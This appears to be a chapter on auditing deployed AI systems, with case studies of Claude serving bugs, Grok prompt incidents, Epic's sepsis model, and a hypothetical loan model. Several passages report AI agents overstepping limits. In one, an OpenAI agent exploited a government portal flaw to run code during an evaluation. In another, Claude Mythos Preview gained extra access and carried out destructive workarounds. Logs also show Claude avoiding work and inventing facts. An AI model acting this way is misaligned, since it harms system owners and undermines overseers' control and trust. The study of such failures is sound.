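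The first was a routing error. From 5 August, about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests went by mistake to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version with a million-token context window, and they got worse answers. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to those servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Reading the model's training code could not have revealed the mistake, because it was in the rules that matched requests to servers.

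The second bug was a wrong setting introduced on the TPU servers on 25 August. A feature meant to speed up the servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. As a result, some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. In its first public notice, which Willison quoted at the time, Anthropic blamed a new release of the software that runs the model and reported 56.5 hours of degraded answers from Claude Opus 4.1. According to the later account, the fault also affected Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

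To write each token, Claude calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks at random among the likely ones. The third bug dates back to December 2024, when Anthropic found and worked around a fault in its TPU program that sometimes dropped the most probable token if the randomness setting was zero. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could produce different results for which token was most probable.

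In late August 2025, engineers rewrote this code to remove the disagreement and took out the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in the compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for the chip. The fault sometimes caused a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens to return completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together).

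Neither method was well suited to catching this fault. An inspector would have seen a sensible repair of a real bug. A tester could have sent the same prompt twice and got one good answer and one bad one. The fault also came and went depending on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed it in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. The company could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4 but withdrew the change there too.

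### Why the evaluations missed them

Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests before releasing changes, and tried each change on a small group first. These checks failed partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so if it writes one wrong token and then corrects itself, the benchmark still records a success. The symptoms also differed between platforms, so users' complaints did not point to a single cause. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's load change.

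A tester's choice of platform mattered a great deal. An auditor who tested Claude through Amazon Bedrock would have had almost no chance of noticing any of the three bugs. Two of them never reached Bedrock, and the routing error peaked there at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, as reported in techtrenches.dev's *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*. According to the newsletter, customers' own monitoring is also little help with this kind of fault, because the software that many companies use to switch between AI suppliers reacts to error messages and logs a poor answer as a success.

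On Hacker News, the engineer Mike Hearn criticised the apparent lack of unit tests (small automatic checks of individual functions). InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes his complaint that Anthropic's main response was to rely more on evaluations of the whole model. The criticism is fair for the third bug, because engineers could have compared the approximate method with an exact one at many batch sizes. But testing that function in isolation might still have missed the bug, since the results depended on which operations ran before and after it.

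### How many requests would reveal the routing error?

Anthropic does not report how much worse the misrouted answers were. Suppose ordinary requests succeed 80% of the time and misrouted ones 70%. If a share m of all requests goes to the wrong servers, the overall success rate falls by:

d = m × 0.1

At 0.8% misrouting, success falls from 80% to 79.92%. At 16%, it falls to 78.4%.

A tester who compares results from before and after the error began needs enough requests in each group to tell this drop from chance. For an 80% chance of detecting the drop, using the usual 5% significance level, the number in each group is approximately:

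n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.8 × 0.2 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, and 0.8 × 0.2 is the variance of a single result. The tester needs about 3.9 million requests per group at 0.8% misrouting and about 9,800 at 16%.

Because the formula squares d, a fault that is 20 times as common takes 1/400 as many requests to detect. At Bedrock's peak of 0.18%, the tester would need about 77 million requests per group. But someone who could send requests directly to the wrong servers would see the full 10-point gap and need only 250 to 300 requests to each kind of server. Recording which server answered each request is therefore far more useful than sending more requests.

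The formula also assumes that each request is independent, but Anthropic's routing was "sticky". Once the wrong server had handled a request, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Suppose every request in a conversation goes to the same server, and a tester sends 1,000 requests as 10 conversations of 100. If 0.8% of conversations are misrouted, there is a 92% chance that none of the 10 reaches the wrong servers. If the system routed all 1,000 requests independently at the same rate, that chance would be 0.03%. If one of the 10 conversations does go to the wrong servers, the tester will think the error affects 10% of requests.

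Spreading the requests over many conversations largely solves this. At 16% misrouting, with 100 requests per conversation, stickiness raises the number of requests needed from about 10,000 to about 14,000 per group. The tester would then run about 140 conversations in each group, and would need more if some conversations cover harder subjects than others.

Sticky routing also made the complaints harder to interpret. Some users repeatedly got poor answers while others noticed nothing, so the reports seemed to contradict each other.

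### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its real production systems. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, describes the next set of faults, which came from three changes to Claude Code and two related products. The changes did not affect the API, the interface through which developers query Claude directly. Continuous tests of the API would have missed all three, because they don't cover the Claude Code software that its users' requests also pass through.

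On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons, from high to medium. At high effort, Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. They could change the setting, but most kept the default, and Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) says that Anthropic's evaluations caught none of the three problems, but that is not quite right for this one. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, along with much shorter waits on most tasks, and Anthropic had judged the tradeoff worthwhile.

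Anthropic introduced the caching bug on 26 March. Claude Code normally sends Claude its earlier reasoning with each new request, so that Claude can see why it made its previous edits. To make old sessions cheaper to resume, Anthropic meant to clear this reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour. By mistake, the program cleared it again on every later turn. Claude kept working but increasingly lost track of its reasons, and users noticed that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

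The bug got past several human and automated code reviews, as well as unit tests, end-to-end tests (which run the whole product), automated verification and everyday use by Anthropic's own staff. A tester who started a fresh session could not trigger it. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so even the right kind of session might not have revealed it. An internal experiment on Anthropic's servers also made the bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

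Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the changes that had introduced the bug. Given all the related repositories, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug but Claude Opus 4.6 did not. The fault lay in how Claude Code, the API and the reasoning feature worked together, so a reviewer who saw only one repository would miss some of the evidence. This suggests that wider source-level inspection can catch such a fault, but the result concerns one bug that Anthropic already knew about. Anthropic does not report how many false alarms Opus 4.7 raised, or whether it would have found the bug without the extra repositories. Anthropic also released Opus 4.7 three weeks after the bug went live.

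The third change, made on 16 April, was a system prompt line telling Claude to write at most 25 words between tool uses, and at most 100 in a final reply unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

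An outside tester would have struggled to see a drop of that size in four days. Marginlab tracks Claude Code's performance by running the program itself on 50 coding tasks a day. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the pass rate has to change by about 13.8 points to be statistically significant over 50 tasks, and by 2.3 points over 1,400. Over four days, or 200 tasks, the threshold would be about 7 points.

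### What one engineer's logs showed

Some users investigated before Anthropic gave its explanation. Stella Laurenzo, who wrote a widely read complaint on GitHub according to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) gives a full version with the same counts, and Claude wrote that version from benvanik's logs. The logs record ordinary work, so this evidence comes from neither inspection nor a designed test.

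The analysis found that Claude had started reading fewer files before editing. The number of files it read per edit fell from 6.6 between 30 January and 12 February to 2.0 between 8 and 23 March, and the share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. The analysis concluded that Claude was reasoning less, and linked the decline to a change that removed the reasoning from users' logs.

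Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on Hacker News (as bcherny) that this change only hid the reasoning and did not reduce it. VentureBeat reports that he praised the care behind the analysis but disputed its main conclusion. He did name two other changes that could have mattered: the lower effort default and "adaptive thinking", introduced with Opus 4.6 on 9 February, in which the model decides how long to reason.

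The weekly figures do not fit either side's explanation very well. Files read per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 the next week, before Anthropic lowered the default effort or started hiding the reasoning. That timing suggests adaptive thinking was the cause. But the figure had already fallen from 21.8 to 6.3 between the last week of January and the first week of February, before Opus 4.6 came out, so it may depend heavily on what work the user was doing. In early March, benvanik also increased the number of simultaneous sessions from between one and three to between five and ten or more, and there was no comparison group.

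A script that caught Claude trying to stop work early or avoid responsibility fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. According to the analysis, benvanik added each phrase to the script in response to a specific incident, so the earlier zero may only reflect that nobody was counting such attempts yet.

Anthropic's three faults may not explain all the problems. In another comment, bcherny described transcripts from a user whose sessions had all requested high effort. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, and Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was the cause. The April account does not list this as a cause. Fortune (2026) reports that users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints. For the first few weeks, neither the company's evaluations nor its staff's use of Claude Code had reproduced the problems.

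### Grok's system prompt

Three incidents at xAI in 2025 show how much a few lines of text can change a deployed system. xAI's chatbot, Grok, answers questions on X, and its system prompt is short enough to read in a few minutes.

In February 2025, users noticed an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI let users see the prompt, so anyone who read it could find the line. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI's Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee and said the company removed the line as soon as people pointed it out.

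In the early hours of 14 May, someone changed Grok's prompt to make it give a particular response on a political topic, according to an xAI statement quoted by VentureBeat. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change got around xAI's review process for prompt changes. xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, prevent unreviewed changes and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

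These measures did not prevent a worse failure on the night of 7 July, when an update to the code that feeds Grok added old instructions to its prompt. Grok then praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies, and xAI disabled it after 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation, in which the company blamed three lines after experimenting with different versions of the instructions. One line told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to follow the tone of the post it was answering, so it tended to echo extremist users.

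The published prompts would not have helped an inspector. Willison notes in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people appears nowhere in the prompt history xAI had released. xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison recommended updating the public record automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

Serving faults can also be obvious. OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026) reports that in August 2026 users of the Grok Lite website received gibberish, which xAI acknowledged as a temporary bug. However, users have no easy way to tell when a fluent answer follows an instruction they cannot see.

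### Are these faults really outside both methods?

Auditors could widen both methods to cover these faults. Inspectors could read the live configuration as well as the code, if the operator kept every version of the configuration under the same review as the code. Testers could use the production path, including the public build and old sessions. The table gives a judgement, made in hindsight, of what each would have caught.

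| Fault | Versioned configuration and wider review | Tests on the production path |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Perhaps; the change that made it worse looked routine | Yes at 16%; at 0.8%, only with separate results for each kind of server |
| Corrupted characters | Perhaps, if the wrong setting was recognisable | Yes, with a simple scan for stray characters |
| Compiler fault | Unlikely | Probably, with a reference to compare against and many batch sizes |
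| Lower default effort | Anthropic made the change deliberately | Anthropic had already measured a slight loss |
| Lost reasoning | Yes, with the related repositories and a good enough reviewer | Yes, in an affected session left idle for over an hour |
| Length limits in the prompt | The line was visible, but its effect was not | Yes, with a broad enough set of evaluations |
| Grok, February | Yes; users found it by reading the prompt | Yes, with questions about Musk or Trump |
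| Grok, May | Yes, if nobody could bypass the review | Yes; users saw the replies |
| Grok, July | Yes, if the record held the prompt actually in use | Yes, with replies to extremist posts |

The two methods could therefore have caught these faults, although they do not usually cover them. The compiler fault was the hardest to catch by inspection, but even there a reviewer could have asked what else the old workaround was doing.

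Detection would have been harder than the table suggests, because each "yes" depends on someone knowing what to look for. Suppose a company has three kinds of chip, five models, four products, three effort levels, and both fresh and idle sessions, which makes 360 combinations. At 250 requests per combination, checking them all for a 10-point drop would take 90,000 requests. Checking for a 3-point drop would take about a million. At the 5% level, each round of checks would also produce about 18 false alarms even if nothing was wrong. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but require more requests.

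A record of changes makes this search much smaller. In 2025, Anthropic could not clearly connect the rise in complaints with each of its recent changes. If engineers know when every change to the code, routing and prompts was made, they can compare results just before and after each one and test only the combinations it could affect. The record has to come from the running servers, since xAI's published prompts were incomplete. According to InfoQ, a Reddit user found Anthropic's length limits still in the prompt after the company said it had removed them. Outsiders can't settle a dispute like that without a reliable record or some way to check which model and settings are running.

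Anthropic said in April 2026 that more of its staff would use the public build of Claude Code. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt, and to release more gradually any change that might make Claude less capable. These commitments address the caching bug and the length limits fairly directly. They would not necessarily have stopped the lower effort default, because Anthropic knew about the loss in quality and accepted it. A setting that does slightly worse on most tasks may be fine for someone who wants a quick fix to a web page but unusable for an engineer who leaves Claude to work alone for half an hour.

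## How do faults in the circumstances of use escape both methods?

A system can also have a context fault, which means that its code, weights and settings all match their specifications but it is wrong for the users, data, permissions or working practices around it. For example, the furniture shop's chatbot usually answers "30 days", which is wrong for hotel customers because they have 14-day contracts.

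There are four kinds of context fault, and one failure can involve several of them:

- **Changed population:** The users or cases differ from those the developers planned for, as with the hotels.
- **Mismatched workflow:** The system does not fit the way people work. For example, the chatbot passes urgent complaints to an inbox that nobody reads at weekends.
- **Excessive permissions:** The system can do more than its job requires. The chatbot only needs to look up orders, but its account can also cancel them.
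- **Incomplete specification:** The requirements leave out what people actually need. The shop asked for short chats, so the chatbot ends them before it has solved the customer's problem.

Checking the code or the answers against the specification will not reveal any of these faults, because the system meets it.

### A sepsis model that met its own definition

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model that calculates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

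Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model's scores against the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals, covering 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, but only 12% of those involved sepsis, and it missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 183 of the patients with sepsis it caught had not received timely antibiotics, and an alert could have helped these patients most.

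The researchers also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The result was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

The gap arose mainly because Epic and the University of Michigan team defined sepsis differently. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the federal government's and excluded scores generated after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong. The model predicted sepsis that clinicians had recognised, but hospitals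 needed warnings about cases clinicians would otherwise miss.

More testing against Epic's labels would have reproduced Epic's figures. Source-level inspection could have found the fault, but only if the inspector was willing to challenge the specification. An inspector with medical knowledge could have questioned the labels, or noticed that the model used antibiotics as a predictor even though a doctor who orders them usually suspects an infection already.

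Results at other hospitals varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

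The population can also change at a single hospital. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts as COVID-19 arrived. Three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, 9% of patients set off an alert each day. Three weeks after, 21% did. The number of patients fell by 35% as hospitals cancelled routine surgery, but the number of alerts still rose by 43%. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would only have raised the share to 14%. The rest of the increase is consistent with the remaining patients being sicker.

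The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been correct. But hospitals had designed many of their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections, so even a correct alert could have prompted the wrong response to a patient with COVID-19.

### What version 2 fixed and what it did not

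In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can tune on their own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Version 2 beat version 1 at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set each site's alert threshold to catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

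| Health system | Alert threshold (out of 100) | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 20.0% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

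The last column reflects a mismatch with the hospitals' workflow. During a patient's first hour, the model's scores are unreliable until the result of a routine blood test arrives, so Epic recommends disregarding them. The researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a result. Hospitals differ in how quickly they can take and process blood. If the excluded cases count as missed, the share of all sepsis cases caught at Michigan is:

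0.60 × (1 − 0.301) = 42%

The same calculation gives 54% for Emory. A faster laboratory could therefore make the model more useful without any change to its code or weights.

The share of flagged patients who have sepsis also depends on how common sepsis is. Of every 1,000 Michigan patients in the analysis, about 41 had sepsis. The model flagged 25 of them and 163 other patients, so 13% of the flagged patients had sepsis. At a hospital where only 10 patients in 1,000 had sepsis, the model with the same error rates would flag 6 of them and 168 others, so only about 3% of the flagged patients would have sepsis.

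In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 of the model for over five months at the Mass General Brigham hospitals before deciding whether to use it. The model scored patients every 15 minutes, but clinicians did not see the scores. Across 198,494 visits, its AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis the researchers used.

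Under the definition most common in research, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the analysis included only scores from before doctors first ordered a lactate test, which they often do when they suspect sepsis. In the four-system study, a similar restriction lowered the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.03. The studies used different methods, so it is unclear how much of version 2's accuracy depends on doctors already suspecting sepsis. Neither study measured whether the alerts save lives.

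### Claude Mythos Preview in internal use

General-purpose models have no single intended workflow, so tests that resemble their use are harder to design. In its risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that the most concerning behaviour in the early pilot came from complex internal use rather than its evaluation suite. It names a lack of coverage as an important root cause and says errors in building its training environments may also have contributed.

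Anthropic responded by adding training tasks that penalised the model for gaining extra access, for destructive clean-ups and workarounds, and for doing more than the user had asked. It made these tasks unlike its evaluations so that the model would not simply learn to pass the tests.

This was only partly a context fault. Anthropic attributes the behaviour mainly to the model generalising badly from its training, so the defect was in the weights and complex use exposed it. The case is still good evidence that a large set of tests can miss what happens in ordinary work. It also shows a benefit of releasing a model in stages, because Anthropic's staff encountered the behaviour before any outside customer had the model. But they took on a risk that nobody had measured. Anthropic acknowledges in the model's system card that "we were not aware of the level of risk that the model posed" when it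 first deployed the model internally.

### The Medicare portal breach

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* reports that the agent's task was to find public data on government spending per person for skin-condition medicines in parts of Victoria. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, describes the agent as an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency.

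OpenAI told the Australian government that the model had found a flaw in the health portal's public interface that let it run its own instructions on the server without logging in. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records.

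These accounts establish that the portal had a vulnerability and that the agent exploited it, but not why the agent went beyond its task or what limits OpenAI had placed on its internet access. Blaming a particular permission setting would therefore be premature.

The agent had no permission to read those internal files, but it could send requests to a live government server. An inspector who reviewed that access beforehand could have asked whether the task required it. But a list of approved websites might not have prevented the breach, because the portal also held public statistics and the harmful instructions went through its public interface. OpenAI would also have needed to restrict the kinds of request the agent could send.

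The breach happened during a behavioural test. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* quotes OpenAI as saying its models were looking up answers "during an internal evaluation". A tester who scored only the final statistic would not have noticed how the agent got it. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past evaluation and training runs, but did not notify the government until 10 September. The government's own systems had not detected the breach.

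### Are field trials and monitoring behavioural tests?

One reply to all these cases is that behavioural testing can continue after release. In a field trial, real users supply the inputs and researchers judge the outputs, which fits the definition of behavioural testing. A staged release also fits if someone examines the results. Monitoring and incident reports also rely on outputs, although nobody chooses the inputs in advance.

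Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, 2026) argue for this kind of continuous auditing because many of AI systems' most consequential behaviours emerge only after deployment. The difficulties they list include changing data, unclear specifications and a lack of correct answers to check outputs against.

The reply is largely right about changed populations. Suppose a hospital has 400 patients and 9% set off a sepsis alert each day. That is 36 alerts, and the count would typically vary by about six through chance. If the rate rose to 21%, there would be 84 alerts, and staff who kept a daily count would notice at once. A rise to 11% would add only eight alerts, so staff would need to keep counting for longer to detect it. The count shows that something has changed, but someone still has to check whether the alerts are accurate.

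Workflow faults are harder to catch in a silent trial, because hiding alerts from staff protects patients from bad ones but also prevents researchers from seeing how staff would respond. Mass General Brigham's silent trial could measure accuracy but not whether nurses would ignore the alerts. In the four-system study, clinicians did see the alerts, which may have led them to order more antibiotics and cultures. The study's definition of sepsis relied partly on those orders, so the alerts could have made the model look more accurate than it was. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch to version 2, which makes a large distortion less likely.

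A randomised trial could avoid this problem by showing alerts for some patients and not others, then comparing death rates. But it would have to be large. About 10% of the sepsis patients in the four-system study died in hospital. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 9%, at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need about 13,500 sepsis patients in each group. The study had 7,401 across all four health systems.

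Monitoring is least useful when the specification is wrong, because staff may keep measuring the wrong thing. Vadlamani and colleagues recount the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants in the US will reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, found that the tool's false positive rates differed by race, and the developer replied that COMPAS met a different standard of fairness. More data would have made both measurements more precise without settling which standard the courts should use. For the sepsis model, the useful step was to ask what clinicians needed to know and when.

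Monitoring real use is a poor substitute for inspecting permissions. The furniture shop needs a few minutes to read its chatbot's account settings and remove the permission to cancel orders. If it relies on monitoring instead, it will learn of the fault only after the chatbot has cancelled someone's order.

Real-world evidence also comes late. The first large multicentre validation of Epic's version 2 appeared more than three years after its release, when hundreds of hospitals were already using it. A silent trial before adoption is quicker and safer, but Wong and colleagues could not run one for both versions because their hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

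Judging real use also puts privacy at risk, because it means looking at real people's records or conversations. In the four-system study, each site reduced that risk by analysing its own patients' data and sharing only the results. OpenAI could search its own evaluation and training runs without reading customers' conversations, but a similar search of ordinary use would be much more intrusive.

Finally, monitoring can find a failure only after it has happened. By the same mathematics as the rule of three, a release must be large enough to produce a fault three times on average to have a 95% chance of producing it at least once. If people report one failure in ten, the release must be large enough to produce 30 failures on average for a 95% chance of at least one report. That many failures may be acceptable if the fault is a wrong refund date, but not if it is a deleted medical record. Starting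 with a small group limits the harm, though volunteers and company staff may use the system differently from later customers.

Incident reports are useful only if they reach someone who can act on them. OpenAI sent its notice to a public inbox for security tips, and Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, did not see it for almost 36 hours. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they can currently choose whether to do so. In November 2026, the government accepted a recommendation to make AI companies report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and it plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

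## How are the two methods combined in one audit?

Auditors learn more if inspectors and testers use each other's results than if they work separately and only add up their findings. An inspector who suspects a fault in a line of code can suggest an input that should trigger it, and a tester who gets a strange answer can ask the inspector to look for the cause. The earlier formula for combined detection leaves out this exchange, so it may underestimate what a well-run joint audit finds.

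A joint audit can follow eight steps:

1. State the claims to check, including who will use the system, and decide what result would disprove each one.
2. List every component, from the training data to the live settings, with its version and who controls it.
3. Inspect the pipeline and write down each suspected fault, along with the wrong behaviour it should cause.
4. Design a test for each suspected fault, and more tests for the claims themselves, because some defects leave no sign in the code.
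5. Trace unexpected test failures back to the code, data or settings.
6. Confirm that the inspected system is the one that is running.
7. Test the production path with inputs like those of current users.
8. Report what remains unchecked.

If a test for a suspected fault finds nothing, the suspicion should stay on the list until the inspector knows whether the fault is harmless or the test failed to trigger it. If the developer corrects the training code and retrains the model, the new weights need their own tests and confirmation.

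### A loan-screening system with four faults

Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate the chance that each loan applicant will default, and its policy is to refuse anyone whose estimated risk is above 12%. The bank claims that the model flags at least 80% of the people who would default. It also claims that, among people who would repay, the refusal rates for salaried and self-employed applicants are within five percentage points of each other. Both claims are meant to cover all current applicants.

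One field in the training data counts the calls each customer received from the bank's debt collectors. The bank makes these calls only after a missed payment, so the field reveals the outcome the model is meant to predict (a leaked label), and it is always zero for new applicants. The test set comes from the same old records, so the model flags 85% of the defaulters in it and seems to meet the claim. An inspector who checks when the bank fills in each field will see the problem and predict a lower score without this field. The tester sets the field to zero for everyone, and the model flags only 55% of the defaulters.

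Next, the tester takes 400 salaried and 400 self-employed customers who repaid past loans. The model would have refused 10% of the first group and 25% of the second, a gap of 15 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 10 to 20). Nobody had predicted this error, so the inspector goes back to the code. One line, which the inspector had read before without noticing anything odd, turns a blank "years with employer" into zero. Most self-employed people leave that box blank, so the model scores them as if they had just started a job.

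The live server still uses last year's limit on estimated risk, 20% instead of 12%. The model file is the correct one, and the auditors' copy makes the right decisions. The auditors can catch the fault by reading the live setting or by sending the live service a single application with an estimated risk of 15%, which falls between the two limits. If 6% of applicants fall in that range, a random sample of 50 applications would miss it about one time in 20.

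Finally, the bank has begun taking applications through a phone app. When the auditors compare this month's applicants with the people in the training data, they find that 30% have no credit history, up from 2%. None of the new customers has had time to repay or default, so nobody can yet measure how well the model works for them. The auditors have to report both claims as unchecked for nearly a third of applicants.

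| If the auditors skip | What survives |
|---|---|
| Inspection | The leaked label, because the old records give the model a good score |
| Tests by group | The subgroup error |
| Tracing | The line that turns blanks into zeros, even if the bank narrows the gap in some other way |
| Both confirmation and production tests | The 20% limit, which either step would have caught |
| Comparison with current applicants | Use of the model on people unlike those in its training data |
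| The list of what remains unchecked | The bank's belief that the results cover the app's customers |

### Hashes, signed builds and attestation

Auditors can start by comparing files to confirm that they inspected the right system. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one digit in a file of weights gives a completely different hash, and with a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If the inspected file and the file on the live server have the same hash, the auditors can treat them as identical.

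Comparing hashes verifies only the files that are hashed. The bank's model file would match even though the limit in the settings is out of date, so the auditors should hash the settings too. Who calculates the hash also matters, because an operator could hash the approved file and run a different one.

Source code needs an extra step, because servers often run a compiled program, which is a different file with a different hash. In a signed build, a build server compiles a particular version of the source, records the hashes of the source and the finished program, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the record is unaltered. If the build is reproducible, auditors can also compile the source themselves and get exactly the same program.

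Auditors can rarely verify weights by repeating the training run, because a second run is expensive and seldom produces identical numbers. They usually have to rely on signed records from the original run, which link the hashes of the data and code to the hash of the weights. The signature shows who vouches for the record, but a compromised training machine could still sign a false one.

Hardware attestation reduces the need to trust the operator. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the operator cannot read or alter. The hardware measures the software loaded there and signs the measurement with a key built into the chip. The auditor then compares it with the measurement of the inspected version. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 simultaneous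 requests, the server produced about 3% fewer tokens per second, and users waited 16% longer for the first token.

The auditor still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the provider has to agree to offer attestation. The auditor also needs to know the correct measurements for the weights and the serving software. Attesting one server does not help with requests that go to another, as some of Anthropic's requests did in August 2025.

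### Why exact comparison often fails

Without the operator's help, an auditor has to compare the answers of the inspected copy with those of the live service. This works well for the bank's model, which gives the same application almost the same score each time. It works less well for language models, partly because they choose tokens at random. An auditor can sometimes remove that randomness by fixing the seed, which determines the sequence of random numbers, or by setting the temperature to zero so that the model always picks the most probable token.

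Rounding can still change the answer. BF16, a common 16-bit number format, has no values between 1 and about 1.0078. If a chip adds 0.0016 and 0.0027 and then adds 1, the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the total rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 leaves it at 1. The order of such additions depends on the type and number of chips and on the batch size. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), crediting researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, explains that a server can give repeatable results for a fixed batch, but users do not control which other requests share their batch.

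*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how such a small difference can change a whole answer. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the model chose "have" and continued from there. Across 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, the accuracy of one small reasoning model on a mathematics benchmark had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. With 32-bit numbers, the variation disappeared on that benchmark.

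Cai and colleagues sent 100 queries to commercial services and to their own copies of the same models, always taking the most probable token, and never got an exact match. So a different answer is not enough to show that a service is running a different model.

### Replaying recorded requests

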